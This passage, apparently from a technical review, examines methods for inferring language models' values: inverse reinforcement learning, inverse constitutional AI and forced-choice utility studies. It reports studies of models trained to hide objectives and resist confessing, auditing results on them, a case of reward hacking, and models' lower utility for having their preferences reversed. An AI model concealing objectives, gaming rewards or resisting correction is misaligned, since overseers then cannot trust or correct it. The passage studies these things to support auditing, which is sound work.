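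A rough calculation shows that this could account for most of the gap. Suppose each weight had a prior variance of 1 (the paper does not report the prior variance) and the data were equally informative about every weight. A log-determinant of −196 then corresponds to a variance of about 0.91 per weight. The precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance, is 1.10, with 1 from the prior and 0.10 from the data. Five times as much data would contribute 0.50, giving a variance of 0.67 and a log-determinant of about −830, which is not far from −897.

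If the single round did use all the pairs, the gap would have to come from the approximation or from incomplete fitting, since the five rounds also had five times as many fitting steps. The approximation alone is an unlikely cause. It discards correlations between weights after each round, but each round would still add roughly as much precision to each weight as it would in a single large batch. In either case, splitting the pairs into rounds would not itself have made the objective easier to identify. To check this, Bou and colleagues could fit all the pairs at once, with as many steps as the five rounds had in total, and report the log-determinant.

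The log-determinant is also misleading for comparing models of different sizes because it is a sum over weights. Bou and colleagues present the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, −1285 over 4,096 weights, as a sign that larger models have more identifiable objectives. But the average per weight is −0.31 for the larger model and −0.44 for the smaller, so if the priors were the same, the larger model's posterior is wider.

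A deeper problem is that separate bell curves understate ambiguity when one weight can be traded for another. In the Shanghai road experiment, fuel use and travel time moved together, so the routes determined the sum of their two weights much more precisely than the split between them. Suppose the precision is 199 in the direction that changes both weights together and 1 in the direction that trades one for the other. The true standard deviation of each weight is then about 0.7, but the approximation with separate bell curves would give 0.1, because it measures how far one weight can move while the other stays fixed. The method is therefore worst at detecting trade-offs between weights, which are a typical form of non-identifiability.

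### Certainty about the wrong reward

Even an exact posterior can narrow around the wrong reward. Suppose training rewards short answers, which also tend to be polite. An observer whose only feature is politeness finds that the trained model's output is the politer one in 75% of pairs. If politeness counts as 1 point, the best-fitting weight is about 1.1, since a reward difference of 1.1 gives a probability of 75% under the Bradley-Terry model. The posterior standard deviation falls from about 0.23 after 100 pairs to about 0.023 after 10,000, so the observer becomes more certain about the weight on politeness, even though training never rewarded it.

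Bou and colleagues' check for an expanding posterior would not reveal the mistake, because the short answers stay polite in every round.

Their uncertainty checks have a similar limit. The method separates uncertainty that comes from the text, such as a borderline offensive remark, from uncertainty about the reward. The auditor is meant to distrust the reward's score for a text when uncertainty about the reward is high. In one test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tried to pick out the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, and an ordinary toxicity classifier about 0.56.

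They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. That follows almost automatically from the form of the model. With separate bell curves, the variance of a text's reward is

$$\text{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(o)^2$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of weight *i*. The researchers had rescaled the features so that an average text scores zero on each of them. The sum therefore grows as a text becomes less typical, whether or not the reward is right. An auditor can use it to spot unfamiliar inputs. It gives no warning about familiar ones, and the polite short answers would all be familiar.

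### Concentrating on the hard pairs

If most pairs are easy to rank, a method might learn more from the hard ones. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One part of the reward learns from every pair, and the other learns only from failures and must meet a stricter standard, such as a larger gap between the two scores. The method can identify failures from its own scores or from labels that mark which texts are toxic. When it uses its own scores, the share of pairs it treats as failures falls from 20% to zero over 100 rounds.

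Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints leave a smaller set of possible rewards, and conclude that their method reduces non-identifiability. The proof is correct but shows little, at least for the version that enforces gaps. Doubling all the weights doubles every gap, so any reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet a stricter constraint if its weights are scaled up. The constraint therefore rules out small versions of a reward but doesn't rule out any set of priorities. It may still help in practice, because a real fitting procedure limits the size of the weights and cannot rank every pair correctly.

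The results on Pythia-410M depend on how the method finds failures. The last column below gives the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, after removing differences in scale and starting point.

| Method | Separation of preferred from other texts (0.5 is chance) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with a Bradley-Terry likelihood | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
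| Failures found from the method's own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version in the last row comes closest to the true reward, but the paper's table shows it further away than standard IRL. Although this version was the best at telling the two kinds of text apart, it recovered the objective least well. The version that did come closer used toxicity labels, and an auditor who could supply those would already know what the training was about.

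If neither text in a pair is toxic, a reward for avoiding toxicity should score them almost equally, and forcing a gap between the scores creates a false difference. Patel and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the data. When few pairs contrasted a toxic text with a harmless one, their method did no better than standard IRL and sometimes slightly worse.

### Retraining on the inferred reward

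All three studies also train a language model on the inferred reward and compare it with one trained on the true reward. This is a harder test than ranking recorded pairs, because training pushes the model toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the record. It therefore tends to expose mistakes that the recorded pairs would not. In the invented case above, training on politeness would produce long, polite answers, and the observer would notice that something was missing.

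Bou and colleagues found reward hacking in a model trained on the mean of their round-one posterior. It learned to answer prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And", which scored well but were useless. Training on the rewards from rounds two to five produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. If the single-round reward in their comparison was this round-one reward, it ranked 76.0% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the five-round reward, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem. The later rounds also used more data, so the improvement is not evidence that using multiple rounds helps in itself.

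The other two studies report how often the retrained models produced toxic text. In the last column, the Pythia rewards came from the ineffective training run, and the SmolLM2 reward came from standard IRL.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward | Trained on a poorer inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
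| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| SmolLM2 360M | not reported | about 4% | about 6% | about 9% |

The 70M result is the most persuasive of these, because the true reward roughly halved toxicity and so did the inferred one. For the 410M model, even the true reward barely changed toxicity, so matching it was easy. In the third row, from Patel and colleagues, failure-aware IRL closed more than half the gap between standard IRL and the true reward.

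Retraining a model successfully with the inferred reward doesn't identify the original objective. Many rewards would lower toxicity, including one that also penalised any mention of religion, and counting toxic outputs would not distinguish them. The training also penalises the new model for drifting from the model it started from, which keeps its outputs close to the kind of text used to infer the reward. A stricter test would compare the retrained model with the model trained on the known objective, using prompts unrelated to toxicity. If the inferred reward contained an unnoticed penalty on religion, the two models would differ on those prompts.

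### What the pairs leave out

All of these methods need outputs from the model as it was before the training in question. Developers have that earlier model, as does anyone studying an open model whose developer released both versions, but members of the public who use a commercial chatbot usually do not. For a driverless car, the equivalent would be the previous software release, run in the same situations.

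The comparison with a baseline also means that the observer can learn only what the training changed. A value that the model already had will not appear in the inferred reward. If both versions flatter their users equally, for example, the observer has no reason to give flattery any weight.

The system under study also never chose between the two outputs in a pair, whereas the ambulance vehicle had two options and took one. The observer pairs a text from one model with a text from another and assumes that the first model would have preferred its own. That assumption is reasonable if the training worked, but it did not hold for the failed run in the study by Joselowitz and colleagues.

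Each objective had only one dimension, which is a bigger limitation for an ethical model. The researchers trained models for low toxicity or for helpfulness, never for both, so no experiment tested whether the method can recover how much of one value a model gives up for another. Bou and colleagues leave objectives with several parts to later work. Their reward also depends only on the reply, not the prompt, so it could not represent a rule such as "agree with the user only when the user is right".

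The resulting reward is also hard to interpret because its features are the model's internal activations, which have no names. Joselowitz and colleagues say they chose a linear reward because each feature has a clear meaning to people, which would be true if the features counted insults or measured relevance. A fire chief could use the 2,048 weights to score a new reply but could learn nothing else from them.

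### Audits that begin without a suspect

The three studies used toxic comments or prompts likely to produce them. The researchers knew which objective they were looking for, even if the fitting algorithm was not given it. An outside auditor may not know which of a model's values deserve attention, and other researchers have tested that situation by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it.

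In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its reward and then to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the auditing game discovered the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it messages through an API did not.

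One team's failure looks like evidence that a model's behaviour alone is not enough to infer its objective, but it is a single case. The team also had neither the model's weights nor its training data. Because training data can reveal an objective even without the weights, the result does not show which kind of access made the difference.

AuditBench repeats the exercise on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours plainly involve ethics, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

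The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with its target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
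| Also have the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Also supply the opening words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Also read reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Also adjust the model's internal activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with the model's inputs and outputs, not its internals. This doesn't contradict the earlier game, because these tools do not observe ordinary behaviour. In one case, the target gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting. When it had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the model was revealing what its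 training conversations looked like. A chat service need not let anyone generate the user's messages this way.

Without such leaks, the results are much weaker. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the more effective training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. The rate was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind a commercial model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted so narrowly may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training.

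Discovery also depends on how often a value affects ordinary conversation. The auditor discovered the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts by chat alone. It discovered a scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when users discussed specific laws, in 1 of 16 attempts on one model. As with the unlimited penalty *h* in the ambulance example, an observer who never tests the right case gets no evidence about the value.

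Asking a model to be honest was no substitute. The adjustment in the last row of the table often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort investigating them.

Whether an auditor needs to see inside a model also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the network that analysed the answers. More queries and more computing helped more than access to internals when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, as one would expect, since that difference is a property of the outputs. Access mattered more for detecting lies and for detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer. But more access did not always help when the auditor met kinds of lies that were not in its training examples.

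Predicting what a system will do is closer to the first of those tasks, so outputs could be enough if they cover the right situations. The auditing games did not test this. An auditor in AuditBench who guessed "favours Russia" succeeded without predicting any answers. The IRL studies did predict answers, but on a topic the researchers had chosen beforehand. An observer could combine the two approaches by proposing a value from an open-ended investigation, fitting a weight to it, and testing the model on held-out decisions where that value conflicts with another.

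## Principles in plain language drawn from recorded choices

A fire chief can't interpret 2,048 unnamed weights but can read a principle such as "choose the more polite reply". Language models can both write and apply such principles. In constitutional AI, a way of training language models, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a language model uses it to judge which of two texts is better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by looking for the constitution that best reproduces a set of recorded choices. The inferred constitution therefore describes past choices rather than a developer's intended values.

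### From choices to principles

Each entry in the record consists of a prompt, two replies and the reply that the chooser preferred. The aim is to find

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the list of original choices, *c* is a constitution of at most *n* principles, and $p_M(c)$ is the list of choices that a language model *M* makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match, so guessing scores about 50%.

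The algorithm has five steps. First, a language model looks at each pair, together with the choice, and proposes several principles that might explain the choice. Because the model treats each pair separately, it proposes nearly the same principle many times. The algorithm therefore clusters the principles by similarity of meaning and keeps one from each cluster at random.

In the fourth step, a language model tests each remaining principle by applying it to each pair. It votes for one of the replies or marks the principle as not relevant. The algorithm compares these votes with the recorded choices. In the last step, it filters out principles that do not help and, by default, those relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top *n*.

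This ranking rewards principles that apply widely as well as those that are usually right. For example, on 648 choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of pairs and was right on 73% of those, a net gain of about 37 votes. A principle favouring overly long replies was right on only 52% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to 80% of all pairs, so its net gain was still about 23 votes.

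Testing and filtering matter more than the other steps. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, agreement fell on every dataset they tried. On choices that went against the language model's usual preferences, the untested principles did no better than guessing. A language model's explanation of a single choice is therefore only a hypothesis until it is tested.

### Ten choices and two principles

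In an invented example, a customer-service assistant drafts two replies to each question and sends one. An observer has a record of ten of these choices and two candidate principles, "send the more honest reply" and "send the longer reply".

| Pairs | The more honest reply is | The assistant sent | Honesty principle | Length principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | longer | the honest, longer reply | 7 right | 7 right |
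| 8 | longer | the less honest, shorter reply | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | shorter | the honest, shorter reply | right | wrong |
| 10 | shorter | the less honest, longer reply | wrong | right |
| Agreement | | | 80% | 80% |

The two principles tie because the more honest reply is also the longer one in eight of the ten pairs. Only pairs 9 and 10 can distinguish the principles, and they cancel out. Honesty and length could easily coincide in a real record, since an honest reply often needs room for caveats. Adding more pairs like the first eight would change both scores by the same amount.

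Putting both principles in the constitution does not solve the problem, because the list does not rank them. A language model that puts honesty first gets pair 9 right and pair 10 wrong, and one that puts length first does the opposite. Both score 80%, but they make opposite predictions whenever the honest reply is shorter.

An observer who can query the assistant should create more pairs of that kind. If the assistant sends the honest, shorter reply in nine of ten new pairs, the honesty principle scores 90% and the length principle scores 10%.

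Findeis and colleagues accept that a principle can match the choices without having caused them. Some of their constitutions for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant replies, but the people who made the choices probably did not follow it consciously.

### Whose choices the experiments used

Findeis and colleagues define the problem for choices by people or AI systems, but their main experiments used only people's choices and artificial ones. The people's choices were between replies from language models and came from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The artificial choices followed known rules, so the experimenters could check the inferred principles against those rules.

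The three artificial datasets contained 30 choices each. The choices in the first followed arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Those in the second favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and those in the third reversed those preferences. The inferred constitutions often came close to the real rules. They raised the language model's agreement with the arbitrary and reversed choices, but there was little room for improvement on the truthful, helpful and polite ones because the model chose such answers without being told to.

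Developers train many language models towards similar preferences, so a model used to explain another's choices may often be able to match them without being given any principles. High agreement would then be weak evidence for the principles. An auditor should also report how often the same model matches the choices without them.

In a harder test, the experimenters reversed all the human choices in AlpacaEval. OpenAI's GPT-4o inferred principles from 65 reversed choices and then tried to predict 65 others. It matched 27% of them without the principles and 66% with them. With 324 choices in each set, it matched 34% without the principles and 61% with them.

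These are large improvements, but always choosing the reply that GPT-4o rejected by default would have scored about 73% in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one. The principles therefore lost some of the information in the choices because the list was short, but they give the observer a description of what the chooser seems to favour.

In the remaining experiments, Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users from 9 and 12 choices, and for two groups in PRISM from 30 and 80. Each constitution improved agreement with the choices it came from but transferred poorly to the other user or group. The researchers had so few choices that they held none back for testing, so the results show how well each constitution fits known choices but not whether it predicts new ones.

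AIMS's *Preference Dissection*, a dataset from a Stanford lab, records which of two replies each of about 32 AI judges prefers across 5,239 items, with the human annotations removed. The same algorithm could produce a constitution for each judge. It would describe how that model judges text, which may differ from how it writes or acts.

### The same principles with different readers

A list of principles yields predictions only when a person or model applies it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the predictions depend on which model applies the list, and how. They had six language models apply lists of up to 30 principles to the three collections of human choices.

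The first experiment kept the principles the same and changed how they were combined. In one version, a language model read the whole constitution and picked a reply. In the other, each principle voted separately and the majority won. The two versions made the same prediction on only 73.4% of held-out pairs, although their accuracy was similar, at 64.5% for the language model and 60.7% for the majority vote.

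When two methods disagree about a choice between two replies, exactly one of them is right. These figures therefore imply that only the language model was right on about 15% of pairs, and only the majority vote on about 11%. Changing the method altered more than a quarter of the predictions but barely changed how many were correct.

Clifford and colleagues explain that a language model can decide which principles matter, resolve conflicts between them, and add criteria of its own. When it does, some of its accuracy comes from the language model rather than the constitution. A majority vote follows a fixed rule, and anyone can count the votes to see why it made a prediction.

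They also compared how different language models apply a single principle. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they voted for the same reply 72.2% of the time. When the same model repeated the task, it matched its earlier votes 80.5% of the time. So most of the disagreement would have occurred without changing models, and changing them added about 8 percentage points. A principle is a poor guide to what the system will do if the same model applies it differently on a second reading.

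A good constitution can be useless if the model applying it is too weak. In the reversed AlpacaEval test, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did no better than guessing when given the same principles that raised GPT-4o's agreement to 66%. Claude models from Anthropic did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but somewhat worse than GPT-4o.

The inferred ethical model therefore consists of the written principles and their reader, including the reader's instructions and any rule for combining votes. An auditor who publishes only the principles leaves out part of the model. Switching to a newer reader may change the predictions even if the principles and the system under study stay the same. Agreement between language models would also not show that a fire chief understands the principles in the same way.

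The choice of language model also affects which principles the algorithm finds. On PRISM, two models produced constitutions that predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, but one included a principle about expressing understanding of the user's concern and the other included one about practical cashflow advice. This is another case of non-identifiability, and a lay reader would get quite different accounts of what people want depending on the model.

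Principles can also be too narrow to be useful. In one AlpacaEval run, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs (0.4%) and was right on all of them. The principles' average accuracy fell from 88% on the training pairs to 59% on held-out ones. The 10% relevance filter in the original algorithm is meant to remove principles like these.

Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles with a procedure called ICAI+, which discards weak candidates early. It refines others by showing a language model cases where a principle succeeded and counterexamples where it failed, then prompting it for a better version. The refined principles often contain exceptions, such as a preference for concrete details unless the prompt requests brevity.

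| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when a language model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between those two methods | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between different models applying one principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the refined principles, an auditor can use the transparent majority vote and lose almost no accuracy. But the last row hardly changes, so the auditor still has to name the language model that produces the votes.

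### Finding the features before naming them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a language model to describe the patterns but not to make the predictions. They turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one reply's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then expresses the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

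A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the replies. Another language model uses that description to label new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels match its actual values better than chance would explain. They then estimate how the feature affects choices, using the same logistic function σ as the Bradley-Terry model:

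$$P(\text{first reply chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature *j*, ℓ is the difference in length between the replies, and α, $\beta_j$ and γ are fitted to the choices. Including length helps prevent its effect from being attributed to a feature that tends to appear in long replies. This would help little in the customer-service example, because only two of the ten pairs separate honesty from length.

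Across seven datasets, mostly of people's choices, the features predicted preferences with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model trained on the same task scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues also checked the features against reasons people had written for their choices. At least one of the pair's active features matched the written reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for inactive features.

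The method can also show what an auditor cannot learn from a record, such as how much the chooser values honesty when both replies in every pair are honest. Movva and colleagues call features that differ between replies "measurable preferences" and features that predict choices "expressed preferences". Measurable preferences depend only on the replies, so an auditor can check them before asking the system to choose.

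The predictions come from the features' numerical values, so they do not depend on how a language model interprets a sentence. A person who relies on the descriptions still has to interpret them, and a short description rarely covers everything a feature responds to. Movva and colleagues say the embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, and they removed questions with objectively correct answers. A method that cannot tell true statements from false ones would have trouble finding a preference for honesty, and might find a preference for cautious wording instead.

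To learn more from each choice, the variant in *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has several personas debate why one option was preferred, then derives principles from their competing explanations. On two datasets of preferences about creative work, it predicted preferences more accurately on average than other methods based on principles or deliberation. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but this doesn't show that the constitutions accurately describe whoever made the choices.

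*Beyond Preferences* (2026) grounds its principles in people's reasons and values. Survey participants strongly preferred its constitution to one from the original method, but training models on the two constitutions made little difference to their benchmark performance.

### When a value and a surface feature go together

All these methods depend on a language model to identify a value behind a set of choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer when a value and a superficial preference explain the choices equally well. The choices belonged to invented users, so the benchmark doesn't record the values of real people or of the models themselves.

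In one kind of case, a user repeatedly chooses an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The language model sees 5, 20 or 40 such choices and then predicts whether the user would prefer an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal agent that promotes justice. Its answer matches the earlier choices on either value (the informal agent) or style (the formal agent).

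The benchmark uses eleven values, including six of W. D. Ross's duties, and pairs them with 20 superficial preferences in settings such as healthcare and finance. Nine language models made about 105,000 predictions in the main experiment.

| Instructions to the language model | Share of predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% |
| Reason step by step first | 25% |
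| Generalise from the user's deeper value | 33% |

Every model followed the value less than half the time, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, as one would expect, because every example supported both explanations equally.

For the same reason, the 70% of predictions that followed the superficial preference were not necessarily mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that people's values don't always guide their choices and that this perfect overlap is a worst case. They checked the materials with people, who predicted the intended choice in 91% of trials and matched options to their descriptions in 98%. But the researchers told those people the relevant values beforehand, so these figures don't measure how well people would do on the same test.

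The benchmark measures which explanation language models choose by default when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and they tend to choose the surface explanation. The result in the last row is more worrying, because there the instructions made clear which kind of explanation to use. The models did well on the checks that told them which values were involved, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty inferring the value from the choices.

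A language model given the first seven customer-service choices might therefore predict that the assistant favours long replies, and miss the role of honesty. The evidence for this is indirect, since the benchmark tested predictions and not written principles. Inverse Constitutional AI also generates many candidate principles, so one about honesty could still be among them. The observer can ensure this by adding principles about the relevant values by hand, but the choices must still include pairs in which the more honest reply is not the longer one.

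Asking a second language model is a weaker safeguard because the models tested partly share a preference for surface explanations. On average, two models in the benchmark gave the same answer 74% of the time. Two models that each followed the value 30% of the time would agree about 58% of the time if their answers were independent. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor using a newer one should test it in the same way before trusting the principles it proposes.

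## Forced choices between values put to language models

An observer who has no useful record of a language model's choices can write dilemmas, put thousands of them to the model, and fit a ranking of values or outcomes to its answers. This is inexpensive and works on any model that accepts messages. The experimenters could compare their fit for the simulated firefighters with the true ranking, but nobody knows a language model's true ranking. The observer can only check how consistent the answers are and whether they predict anything else the model does.

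### Utilities for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes to choose between. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described one pair, asked which outcome the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers usually repeated a prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options. The data for each pair are the share of replies that favoured each outcome.

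They fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome *o* as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The outcome with the higher draw wins:

$$U_o \sim \text{Normal}(m_o, v_o), \qquad P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $m_o$ and $v_o$ are the mean and variance for outcome *o*, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 much as the logistic function does. Suppose two outcomes have means 1 apart. If each has a variance of 0.5, the better one is chosen 84% of the time. If each has a variance of 2, it is chosen 69% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model has only one number per outcome, so it can represent the second result only as a smaller difference in value. The variance lets the observer record that a language model's answers about one particular outcome are erratic, whatever the alternative.

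With 500 outcomes there are nearly 125,000 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers start by comparing each outcome with a fixed number of randomly chosen others, and fit the model. They then pick new pairs from those whose outcomes have close estimated means and have appeared in few comparisons. They put these pairs to the language model, fit again and repeat. This predicts choices more accurately than asking about the same number of randomly picked pairs.

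The main finding is that larger and more capable models gave more coherent answers. One measure is how often three choices form a cycle, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Answers decided by coin flips would form a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Larger models' utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

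Coherent answers alone are not enough to support Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that value systems have emerged in these models. A system could be indifferent between saving a life in one country and saving a life in another, and break every tie in alphabetical order. It would never produce a cycle, swapping the order of the options would not change its choices, and the Thurstonian model would fit its answers very well. Coherence shows that the system applies a stable rule to the questions, but that rule may or may not matter elsewhere.

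In one experiment, the researchers asked open questions rather than forcing a choice between two options. For example, they asked which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, then checked whether the reply was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was that option more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence, although the model is still only describing a choice. Mazeika and colleagues say that they mainly measure stated preferences.

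### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results concern how many lives of one kind a model would trade for another. For each kind *X*, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then calculated how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. Its choices also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model's answers may deny such preferences when someone asks directly.

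These rates are hard to interpret without the slope *a*, which measures how much the model's answers respond to the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope, the exchange rate between them is

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

Suppose a model's utility for a life in Japan is 0.23 higher than for a life in the United States. With a slope of 1, it would trade 1.26 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and with a slope of 0.1, it would trade ten. A rate of ten to one can mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that it does so only slightly and its choices depend little on the number of lives. The researchers checked that the curves fit well, but a good fit is compatible with either explanation. An auditor should also look at the raw answers to see whether GPT-4o picks one life in Japan over nine in the United States.

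Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strong preferences, a result that would matter more for an AI system that acts on its own. Mazeika and colleagues call this concerning, but say it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Sixteen values and an Elo rating

An auditor usually wants to know about a model's broad values, such as honesty. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived 16 values, including Privacy, Truthfulness and Care, from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their method, LitmusValues, infers how a model ranks these values from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

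Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting the other AI down would halt promising trials for terminal patients. The system under study has to decide whether to hide the deception in its report. Claude also labelled each action with the values that support it. Human raters checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated how strongly each value supported the action, giving an average of 4.25 out of 5.

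Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other one. Chiu and colleagues turn these results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If Truthfulness has rating $R_T$ and Protection has rating $R_P$, the expected score for Truthfulness is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_P - R_T)/400}}$$

When Truthfulness wins, its rating rises by *K*(1 − *E*) and Protection's falls by the same amount, where *K* sets the size of the steps. Suppose Truthfulness is rated 1000, Protection is rated 1100, and *K* is 32. The expected score for Truthfulness, *E*, is then 0.36. If the model tells the truth, Truthfulness rises by 20.5 points to 1020.5 and Protection falls to 1079.5. If the model lies to protect the patients, Truthfulness falls by only 11.5 points, because that result was more likely.

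The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with 400 points equal to a reward difference of about 2.3. But Elo updates the ratings one match at a time, so the order of the dilemmas affects the result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses these dilemmas, recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the matches (bootstrapping), so the result depends less on one particular order.

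An Elo rating measures how often a value is on the winning side in this set of dilemmas, which is not quite the same as how much weight the model gives that value. If professionalism usually supports the same action as truthfulness, it will usually win when truthfulness does. The ratings also don't account for the stakes. For example, a model might reveal someone's address to save a life but not to settle a bet, so its rating for Privacy would depend on how many of the dilemmas involve lives and how many involve bets.

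All the leading models that Chiu and colleagues tested ranked Privacy first or second, but their rankings of Care differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI teacher told to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Of these four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, which ranked Care highly, chose to report it.

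A single ranking can also hide differences in how a model prioritizes values for humans and for other AI systems. When the researchers ranked the two separately, Justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher for humans across ten models, while Communication ranked 6.3 places higher for AI systems. An auditor who used the combined ranking would predict the models' choices less accurately in both cases.

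Chiu and colleagues propose using the rankings as an early warning of risky behaviour. Actions associated with Truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power, and actions associated with Care were 69% more likely to involve deception. But Claude supplied both the value labels and the risk labels, so these figures partly reflect how the dilemmas are written. For example, a dilemma about caring for someone often includes a kind lie as an option.

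A comparison with HarmBench, a separate test of whether attackers can get a model to help with serious harm, avoids that problem. Across 28 models, those with higher Privacy ratings tended to have safer HarmBench results, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51 (on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones), while higher Care ratings went with less safe results, at −0.48. The ratings therefore give some information about behaviour outside the dilemmas. However, the correlation for Privacy does not show that valuing privacy makes a model safer, because a developer that trains its models heavily to refuse dangerous requests might raise both their Privacy rating and their HarmBench score.

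### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of one value a language model will give up for another, which a ranking does not show. It uses a cognitive model that psychologists built to explain polite speech in people. In each scenario, someone asks what a speaker thought of their cake, poem or presentation. The language model is told the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies.

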